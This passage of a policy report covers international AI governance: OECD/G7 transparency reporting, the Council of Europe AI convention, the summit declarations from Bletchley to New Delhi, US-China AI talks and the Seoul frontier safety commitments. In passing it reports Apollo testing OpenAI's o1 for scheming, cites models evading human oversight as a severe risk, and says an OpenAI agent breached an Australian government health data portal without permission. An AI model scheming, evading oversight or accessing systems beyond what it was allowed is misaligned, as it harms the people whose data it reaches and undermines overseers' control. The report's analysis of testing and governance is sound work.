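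The published answers vary greatly in detail. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers yes to question 1f and refers readers to its answer to 1c. There it reports working with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". It says that Apollo tested its o1 model for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own, and that METR tested the model's ability to act autonomously and do AI research. OpenAI also gave more than 100 external red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o over several months before releasing it.

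Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared nine minutes earlier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered question 1c in one sentence that begins, "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub". It gave the same reference for external evaluations in its answer to 1f.

This contrast doesn't show that OpenAI relied more on outside testers, because Anthropic's website may well have contained more detail than OpenAI's paragraph. But Anthropic can edit its website at any time, so its report is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025. OpenAI's answer is a better record, though it describes past examples and doesn't commit the company to outside tests of its next model.

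The OECD replaced the questionnaire in May 2026. The new version, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, lets organisations tick "Independent third-party red teaming" in a list of more than a dozen practices. This is narrower than "expertise", so a professor's comments would no longer be enough. A new question about how an organisation decides to deploy a system also includes independent testing as one kind of evidence the organisation might require.

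The table compares the new questionnaire with the five details of an operational procedure.

| Detail | What an organisation reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Whether third parties did red-teaming, and whether a national AI safety institute took part | The testers' names and who paid them |
| Trigger | Whether it uses the practice at all, before or after deployment | Which models outsiders tested, and whether they did so before release |
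| Method | Which kinds of test it uses | How long testers had, and whether they saw the model without its safeguards |
| Consequence | Who decides on deployment, and what evidence they need | What happens after a bad result |
| Check | Its own answers, for whose accuracy it is responsible | Any outside confirmation |

An organisation may volunteer the details listed in the third column, and a careful one probably will. But a company can tick the same box whether it hired a contractor for one day or for two months.

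### Who has answered and what the answers contain

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of that year. By the end of November 2026 it listed 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had reported in both years.

Government encouragement seems to matter. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire. Pledges have been a less reliable sign that an organisation will report. At the launch, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to report, and about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Those that had not included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI. Some may still report, since the OECD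 accepts reports at any time, but they missed the 1 September deadline for its next analysis.

Neither Meta nor xAI is named in the list, and no Chinese organisation has reported. Participants must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China's endorsement of the G20 principles doesn't meet this condition.

*G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Many organisations also used red-teaming or AI tools to test their systems. The OECD acknowledged that comparability was "sometimes limited", partly because its broad definition of advanced AI let very different organisations take part.

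Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey of people working on AI, and interviewed some of the people who had designed or used the questionnaire. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Answers are therefore difficult to compare even when two companies answer the same question in full, because one may be describing a company policy and the other a specific model.

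Most of the organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans and trials. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures showing whether the programmes worked. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the staff to give more. These companies already publish their own safety documents and can direct readers to them.

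They attributed part of the problem to the questions, many of which prompted a company to confirm that it had a practice without describing it. The new tick boxes make the answers more uniform, but they have the same drawback, because a company may tick a box and give little detail in the open questions that follow.

### Whether reporting changes what companies do

When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) claimed that participants "provide comparable information on their AI practices". According to the OECD's own evidence, this was only partly true of the first round. The claim is stronger for the new questionnaire, because anyone can count how many developers report third-party red-teaming, which was not possible with the code alone. Empty boxes are also useful, because a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers, or a government about to award a contract, could ask a supplier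 why it left one empty.

Such uses would give companies a reason to improve, but participants strongly objected to the most obvious one, any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo who interviewed 11 of the participating organisations also met objections to their own proposal for scoring reports. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since a frank company might score below one that writes vaguely and ticks every box. If the OECD makes companies too easy to compare, some will probably stop volunteering.

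The main objection to the scheme is that a company can complete the questionnaire without changing anything it does. A developer that has never let an outsider test its models can leave one box empty, fill in the rest and have its report published. The OECD sets no minimum standard and does not review or verify what organisations submit. It also warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. The estimate of three to four hours fits this objection, because creating new practices would take longer than that.

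Several participants, however, told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues also thought the process could help an organisation find gaps in its governance. These are real benefits, but the evidence comes from volunteers describing their own experience, and better communication inside a company does not add an outside test. The effect is probably larger for a small firm that has never written down its policies than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which had published theirs before the questionnaire existed.

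One way to test the objection is to compare the reports of the 16 organisations that reported in both years. If reporting changes behaviour, some of those that described no outside testing in 2025 should describe it in 2026. The comparison will be difficult because the OECD changed the question in between. A company that reported outside expertise in 2025 and ticked third-party red-teaming in 2026 may have hired its first outside testers, or may just be describing the same arrangement under a new label.

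On present evidence, the objection is mostly right about the largest developers. The questionnaire makes their claims easier to compare, but no one has shown that it has changed how they test their models. The EU code of practice requires signatories to use external evaluators under certain conditions. Bogen and colleagues proposed a smaller step that would fit a voluntary scheme. Organisations would disclose whether anyone independent had audited any part of their report, who did it and when, and what the auditors found.

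## How states bargained over private companies in the Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states include the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Once enough states have ratified the AI convention, it will create legal duties for them, unlike the OECD principles and the G7 code.

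The negotiators accepted early that the treaty should cover governments' own use of AI, but they argued about private companies until the final weeks. Because a treaty binds states, they were arguing over whether each state would have to hold companies to the same rules as its own agencies.

### Who negotiated and who drafted

The Council's governments set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. In December 2021 it recommended one that would apply to both public and private actors. The committee's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began work on the treaty in 2022. Every member state had a vote. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part as observers, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews, found that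 the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although neither the EU nor the United States belongs to the Council.

The observers also included 68 representatives of civil society and industry. They could speak at plenary meetings, but a drafting group restricted to potential parties discussed and revised the text without them. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) overstates their role by describing them as "participating in the negotiations together with States".

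Accounts conflict on how the drafting group was created. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the committee never formally decided this, but the Council's secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if it had. De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, however, quotes the committee's list of decisions from January 2023, which refers to a decision at its second plenary meeting to create the group. That month, observers raised their concerns, but the committee kept the group closed while promising an "inclusive and transparent" process.

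Private drafting can reasonably be justified because it lets delegates try out a compromise without having to defend it at home the next day. The American delegates particularly needed this freedom because, as Hoxtell found, Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and they had no comprehensive domestic policy to guide them. The Council also had a precedent for private drafting in its 2001 Cybercrime Convention.

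Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that this was the wrong precedent. Civil society had helped shape the Council's more recent update of its data protection convention and had attended every meeting of the earlier AI committee. In a joint statement of July 2023, civil society groups added that the new committee's terms of reference called for their "meaningful participation". The exclusion also left them little time, and De Capitani, a trustee of an advocacy group that took part as an observer, expected observers to have less than 24 hours with the revised text at the final meeting in March 2024.

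The meetings were closed, but by June 2023 Euractiv had obtained the American proposal on private companies and published its wording.

### How the text on companies changed

The first version, known as the zero draft, was narrower than the 2021 recommendation. According to Statewatch, its rules applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector. The starting text was therefore already close to what the United States wanted. In comments compiled in September 2022, several delegations asked for the convention to cover the private sector, but the United Kingdom did not.

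According to Hoxtell, American officials had two main reasons for this position. They wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly as a tool in their rivalry with China, and they did not want to make commitments on regulating companies that went beyond domestic policy. The Biden administration could issue executive orders under existing law, but it could not promise legislation that Congress had not passed.

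At a plenary meeting in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023, the United States proposed letting states opt in to covering private companies. According to Euractiv's report, *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), the treaty would have covered AI used by or for public bodies, and each state could then "declare the extent" to which it applied more widely. A state could therefore leave companies out by doing nothing, whereas most treaties require a state that wants less than full coverage to file a reservation, which draws attention to its refusal. The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies.

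The EU opposed leaving companies out, but it could compromise more easily because its own AI Act, then still in the legislature, would regulate companies in the EU regardless of the treaty's terms. A weak treaty rule on companies would therefore mostly harm people outside the EU. The Commission mainly wanted to avoid a conflict between the two texts, and it had slowed the treaty talks until it received a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text.

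The December 2023 draft still contained bracketed text and alternative options. In January 2024, ECNL's *Open letter CoE AI Convention negotiators do not water down our rights* warned that several options would let states limit the treaty to public authorities. *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*, an open letter published by ARTICLE 19, asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. The plenary later that month ended in stalemate. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign the treaty over its coverage of private companies.

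Negotiators settled on a compromise in March. On 18 April the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May.

### What Article 3 requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius that September. Article 3 sets out the compromise. Under it, the treaty covers activities from an AI system's design to its retirement that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

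Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report counts contractors among these private actors, so a ministry cannot avoid the rules by hiring a company to run its benefits system. The main duties, in Chapters II to VI, cover matters such as discrimination, privacy, complaints and risk assessment, and a state may often meet them with laws it already has.

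The treaty comes closest to requiring outside testing in Chapter V. States must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The drafters did not specify who should do the testing, so an agency could test its own system. A separate article requires each state to have an independent body with adequate powers and resources to oversee compliance with the convention. This provides part of the check that the OECD and G7 texts lacked, but the body does not necessarily test systems itself.

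Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from companies that are not working for a public authority. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, acknowledging the risks is not enough, but the measures can be administrative or even voluntary. A government that chose the second option could therefore rely on an industry code, if the code was consistent with the treaty's purpose and did not weaken the state's existing human rights obligations.

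A state must declare which option it has chosen when it signs or ratifies. The main difference from the American opt-in is that every party has some duty concerning companies and must state publicly how it will meet it. "Other appropriate measures" is still constructive ambiguity, and the state that uses the phrase initially decides what it means. States can amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but Article 3 does not prevent a state from reducing its commitments instead.

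Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. Such activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. A party may choose to apply the convention to them, but it does not have to declare whether it does. Parties must report on how they implement the convention, but these reports do not specifically cover the exemption, so outsiders may not learn how often a government relies on it.

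Despite its national security exemption, the convention still applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and to systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. National defence is outside the convention. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's work on an unreleased frontier model would therefore often fall outside the convention, even in a state that applied it fully to companies.

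### One hiring system in Norway and Ukraine

Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures. Suppose both countries have ratified the treaty and it is in force, and a company sells the same applicant-ranking software in both. Private employers in Oslo and Kyiv each reject a job applicant whom the software ranked low, and each ranking significantly affects the applicant's rights.

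Norway must have measures that give the applicant enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority, to the extent that its international obligations require remedies. It must also require risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before the software is first used. Ukraine must address the risk that the software ranks people unfairly, but it could do so through, for example, a voluntary code for recruiters. The applicant in Kyiv might have no way to complain under such a code, though Ukrainian law could provide one.

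If a Ukrainian ministry used the software to hire civil servants, Ukraine would have the same duties as Norway. An applicant's protection under the convention would then depend on whether a ministry or a private company in Kyiv had rejected them.

| Who uses the software | Norway's duty | Ukraine's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A private employer | Apply Chapters II to VI | Address the risks by other appropriate measures |
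| A ministry, or a company working for it | Apply the convention | Apply the convention |
| An intelligence service, to protect national security | No duty to apply the convention; other international law still applies | The same |
| The armed forces, for national defence | Outside the convention | Outside the convention |

The difference for private employers may shrink, since Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act if it joined.

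### Signatures and ratifications by October 2026

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Fifteen of the 20 states belong to the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

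Only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reported. The EU declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. Norway and Ukraine had filed their declarations when they signed but had not ratified. The remaining signatories had not filed declarations, but they were not in breach because they could still do so on ratification.

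The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027 even if all four had come the next day.

### Whether the choice saved the treaty or emptied it

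There is good evidence that the choice kept the United States and its allies involved. All five states that had reportedly threatened not to sign eventually signed, three of them on the first day. The flexibility may also have attracted smaller states. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to national institutions, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. This is weaker evidence than the threats, because a minister signing a treaty is likely to praise it.

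The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan had no vote in the Committee of Ministers (De Capitani pointed this out for the United States and Canada), so the Council of Europe could perhaps have adopted a stricter treaty without them, though it would have had less reach. So far the wider participation consists only of signatures, since none of these states has ratified the treaty or declared how it would treat companies. The only party to have ratified is the EU, which did not need the flexible clause.

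De Capitani feared that the treaty would be "an empty shell", hardly different from the OECD principles. He wrote before the final negotiations, and some of his complaints no longer apply. For example, he objected that the December 2023 draft did not expressly protect privacy and personal data, but the final treaty has an article on both. His complaint about prohibited uses is better supported by the final treaty. The zero draft had an article on prohibited AI practices, but the final treaty requires each state only to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on certain uses.

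Hoxtell concluded that exempting most private-sector activity would probably limit the treaty's effectiveness. The treaty does not fully exempt this activity, since a state that did nothing about companies would be in breach, but the duty may be very light in practice. If the United States ratified and chose other appropriate measures, it could argue that the voluntary commitments it obtained from AI companies in 2023 already met part of its obligation. Another party could dispute this in negotiations or at a meeting of the parties, but the treaty gives no court the power to settle the matter.

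The criticism that the convention is empty is much less convincing for public authorities. Every party must apply the convention to them, and the only reservation available lets federal states limit their obligations where constituent states have jurisdiction. The convention could therefore matter most to people dealing with government agencies in countries outside the EU that have few AI rules of their own. It will probably add little for companies in the EU, which are already subject to the AI Act.

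Parties must report within two years of joining on what they have done about both public bodies and companies. The first deadline cannot fall before 2029. Ukraine's declaration names no measures that the country plans to take.

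## What governments agreed at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

While the Council of Europe's delegates argued over private companies, governments began a separate series of AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one non-binding declaration, which a government could endorse within days and without planning to change anything.

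### How the host prepares a declaration

The host government writes a draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. Their officials comment, the host revises, and this continues until the host thinks enough governments will accept the result. This resembles the single negotiating text procedure, except that the drafter has a stake in the outcome, since the host wants a successful summit and usually has a theme to promote. Governments do not vote. One that dislikes the final version can leave its name off, but the others can still go ahead, so an objector has influence only if the host badly wants its name on the list.

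On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the New Delhi declaration, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft to a working party of EU member states, under the title *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The number of countries was still blank, and the list of endorsers read "A", "B" and "C". The final text differs from this draft only in minor points of spelling, grammar and punctuation, so any objections to the substance in those last nine days did not change it.

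Even so, the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after it was widely expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). As the wording had barely changed, India probably spent the extra time collecting signatories, though delegates may also have asked for changes that India refused.

Countries kept endorsing the New Delhi Declaration after the summit, when they could no longer change its text. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quoted India's IT minister as announcing endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 three days later. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026)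 has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

### How China and the United States endorsed one text at Bletchley

British officials had settled the Bletchley Declaration before the summit began, and the government published it on the first day. In the preceding weeks, the press reported that Downing Street officials were discussing the wording with counterparts in China, the United States and the EU. Some British politicians thought China should not have been invited, and the former prime minister Liz Truss asked for the invitation to be withdrawn. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening along with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

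The UK government told Parliament in a written statement that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit, but it did not say which foreign government had asked for which words. The best available evidence is the text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). American officials could point to its passage on a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Its passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build capacity are in line with China's own proposals for governing AI, published two weeks earlier, which stressed every country's equal right to develop the technology. These passages do not prove that China won a concession, because India, Kenya and Brazil also had reasons to want them.

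Governments also twice referred to differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which meant that neither China nor the United States had to change its domestic policy.

The Bletchley Declaration's choice of subject probably helped secure agreement as much as its wording did. The declaration concentrates on misuse and loss of control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and neither the United States nor China would gain if a criminal group built a biological weapon. It does not mention military AI or trade in advanced chips, although the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China two weeks before.

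### What the Bletchley Declaration required

In the strongest paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some dangerous narrow systems, that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and accepted that nobody fully understands these models' capabilities. China and the United States had not endorsed such a statement together before.

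The verbs are much weaker. The firmest, "resolve", occurs four times. Governments resolved to work together, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research, and to sustain a global dialogue. These are all promises to keep talking or studying. The governments also promised to act on frontier risks, but only "as appropriate", and some form of the word "appropriate" appears nine times in a text of about two pages.

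The Bletchley Declaration did not require developers to do anything. The governments affirmed that those building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluations, and encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could have met these expectations by testing its own model and publishing a paragraph about it. The closest the declaration came to outside testing was an item in the governments' own agenda about developing "relevant public sector capability". Governments could use that capability to test companies' models, but no company agreed in the declaration to let them.

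On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group went further by supporting a statement on government testing of new models before and after release. The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies, but not China. The British chair issued the statement in his own name.

The shared scientific report was also arranged outside the Bletchley declaration, which calls for a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of risks but does not commission a report or name anyone to write one. The statement to the UK Parliament lists the "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, as a separate outcome, next to Britain's new AI Safety Institute. Bengio's group published an interim version before the Seoul summit and a full *International AI Safety Report* before Paris, and a second edition came out before New Delhi. The only dated follow-up in the declaration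 is that the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The most durable results of Bletchley were therefore ones the host arranged separately from the text, although Bengio's group could fairly claim that the declaration gave it a mandate.

### Seoul and the problem of thresholds

Governments adopted two main texts at Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not endorse their statement.

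The ministers were more specific than their predecessors at Bletchley. They wanted to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they gave possible examples, such as a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons or one that evades human oversight. They also planned to develop shared testing guidelines through their safety institutes. They did not set any thresholds, but planned to keep working on them with companies, which made a separate pledge at the same summit. The ministers hoped to have proposals before the next meeting in France.

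A threshold would have supplied the trigger that Bletchley lacked, but the statement governments endorsed in Paris nine months later contained no thresholds.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris statement

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The priorities in the final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, included access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and open markets. The endorsers also wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the statement, including China and India.

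The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. A British spokesperson gave nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security.

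Britain's reason for not signing the Paris statement is less convincing because it didn't keep to it. A year later, the same government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more practical detail on global governance than the Paris statement and only a few vague words on security. Perhaps British ministers decided that staying out had achieved nothing. At the time of the Paris summit, critics suspected them of following Washington, which the ministers denied. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

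### What New Delhi gave up and gained

India organised its text around seven "Chakras", or pillars, which include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not occur in the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

The New Delhi text may contain a milder version of a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the Indian drafters worked from the older sentence, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and removed the urgency. The New Delhi text then expresses support for "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

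The endorsers also took care not to commit themselves to anything. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and in six places they "take note" of an initiative, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving it. They no longer "resolve" to do anything. The declaration contains nothing on outside testing, except arguably the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may use. Testing institutes could use the collection, but the declaration does not give them access to any models.

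The gains were mainly for countries that neither build frontier models nor expect to. The declaration refers to a charter on spreading access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook for training workers. Ethiopia or Bhutan may well benefit more from these than from a paragraph on frontier AI. The range of endorsers was also remarkable, including both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which is fair, though no earlier AI summit had produced a binding commitment either.

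### Whether more endorsers meant a weaker text

| Text | Endorsers | China and the United States | Language on safety | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Both | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Public capability for testing; no duty to admit testers |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | United States only | Safety named as a main goal, with innovation and inclusion | Support for government safety institutes |
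| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | Examples of severe risks, and a plan to identify thresholds | Shared guidelines planned through the institutes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China only | AI should be safe; earlier summits praised | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Both | "Safety" and "risk" absent | None |

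In the table, the most specific text on severe risk had 28 endorsers, and the one with 92 doesn't mention risk. This seems to suggest that each additional government objected to something and the drafters removed whatever anybody disliked, but there are reasons to doubt that explanation.

New members probably do not explain why the text was diluted. Of the 29 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, 27 also endorsed New Delhi, with only Nigeria and Türkiye missing. Governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were therefore at least willing to say nothing about it in 2026. Of the 63 countries that endorsed New Delhi but not Bletchley, 21 are members of the EU, which had itself endorsed Bletchley, so countries such as Sweden and Portugal seem unlikely to have insisted on deleting the word "risk".

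The number of endorsers also depends partly on which countries were invited. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting, and its declaration ends with a list of the countries "represented" there. Nobody asked the other sixty or so countries whether they could accept its wording, and many might have accepted it.

The other explanation is that governments and their priorities changed. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration was hostile to much of what its predecessor had endorsed. The hosts also had different priorities. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit, France chose "action" and India chose "impact". Each host wrote the first draft of its summit's text, so a host that cares most about access to computing will produce a text about that, however many countries attend.

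This second explanation fits the evidence better, but it needs amending, because one government whose endorsement the host badly wants can weaken a text more than sixty governments the host could do without. India had just seen France lose the American endorsement, so it had good reason to write something Washington could accept, and phrases such as "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led" would have helped. The Seoul summit also fits this account, since ministers there agreed on more detail about severe risks in a statement that China did not endorse. With only four summits, and with the hosts, guests and American president all changing between them, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence. A host could learn more by asking all 90 countries to endorse the Bletchley paragraph on frontier risk and recording which ones refused.

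### Two names for one US-China dialogue

In September 2026 China and the United States discussed AI bilaterally. Their officials held a first conversation on it as part of trade talks, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington later that month, the two governments published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed rather than a common text.

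The American and Chinese accounts both said the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and continue a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is looser than constructive ambiguity, in which the parties accept the same vague wording.

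The planned US-China incident channel still lacks definitions, which matter more than its name. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably find technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites without permission. That had already happened several times in 2026, including when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Without a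 hotline, a government breached this way might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack.

Pre-release testing was also on the agenda. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Afterwards he emphasised military AI instead, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting also promised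 greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. VOA also quoted Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a position that would be hard to reconcile with guardrails of any strength.

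The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue, which officials were still preparing. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next session and named Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Public reports do not make clear whether the 27 November session took place.

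## How companies turned the Seoul commitments into safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company pledged to set its own thresholds for severe risk, while ministers at the Seoul summit only planned to identify thresholds. Each company would also publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

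### Where the text came from

The official version, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not name a drafter or describe any talks with the companies, so it is unclear who asked for which words. The main ideas can be traced more clearly to earlier company policies. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all three companies had set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were inadequate, and had said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

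The British government had encouraged this shortly before the Bletchley summit, when it asked companies to publish their safety policies and issued a paper on good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The paper describes the same sequence as the Seoul text, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and are ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

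Most likely, then, a few companies wrote policies, British officials turned them into general guidance, and the Seoul commitments extended that guidance to companies that had no policy. If so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had little new work to do after signing, since they had already done most of what the commitments called for. A company like Samsung or Mistral AI had much more to do.

### What the companies promised and what they could decide

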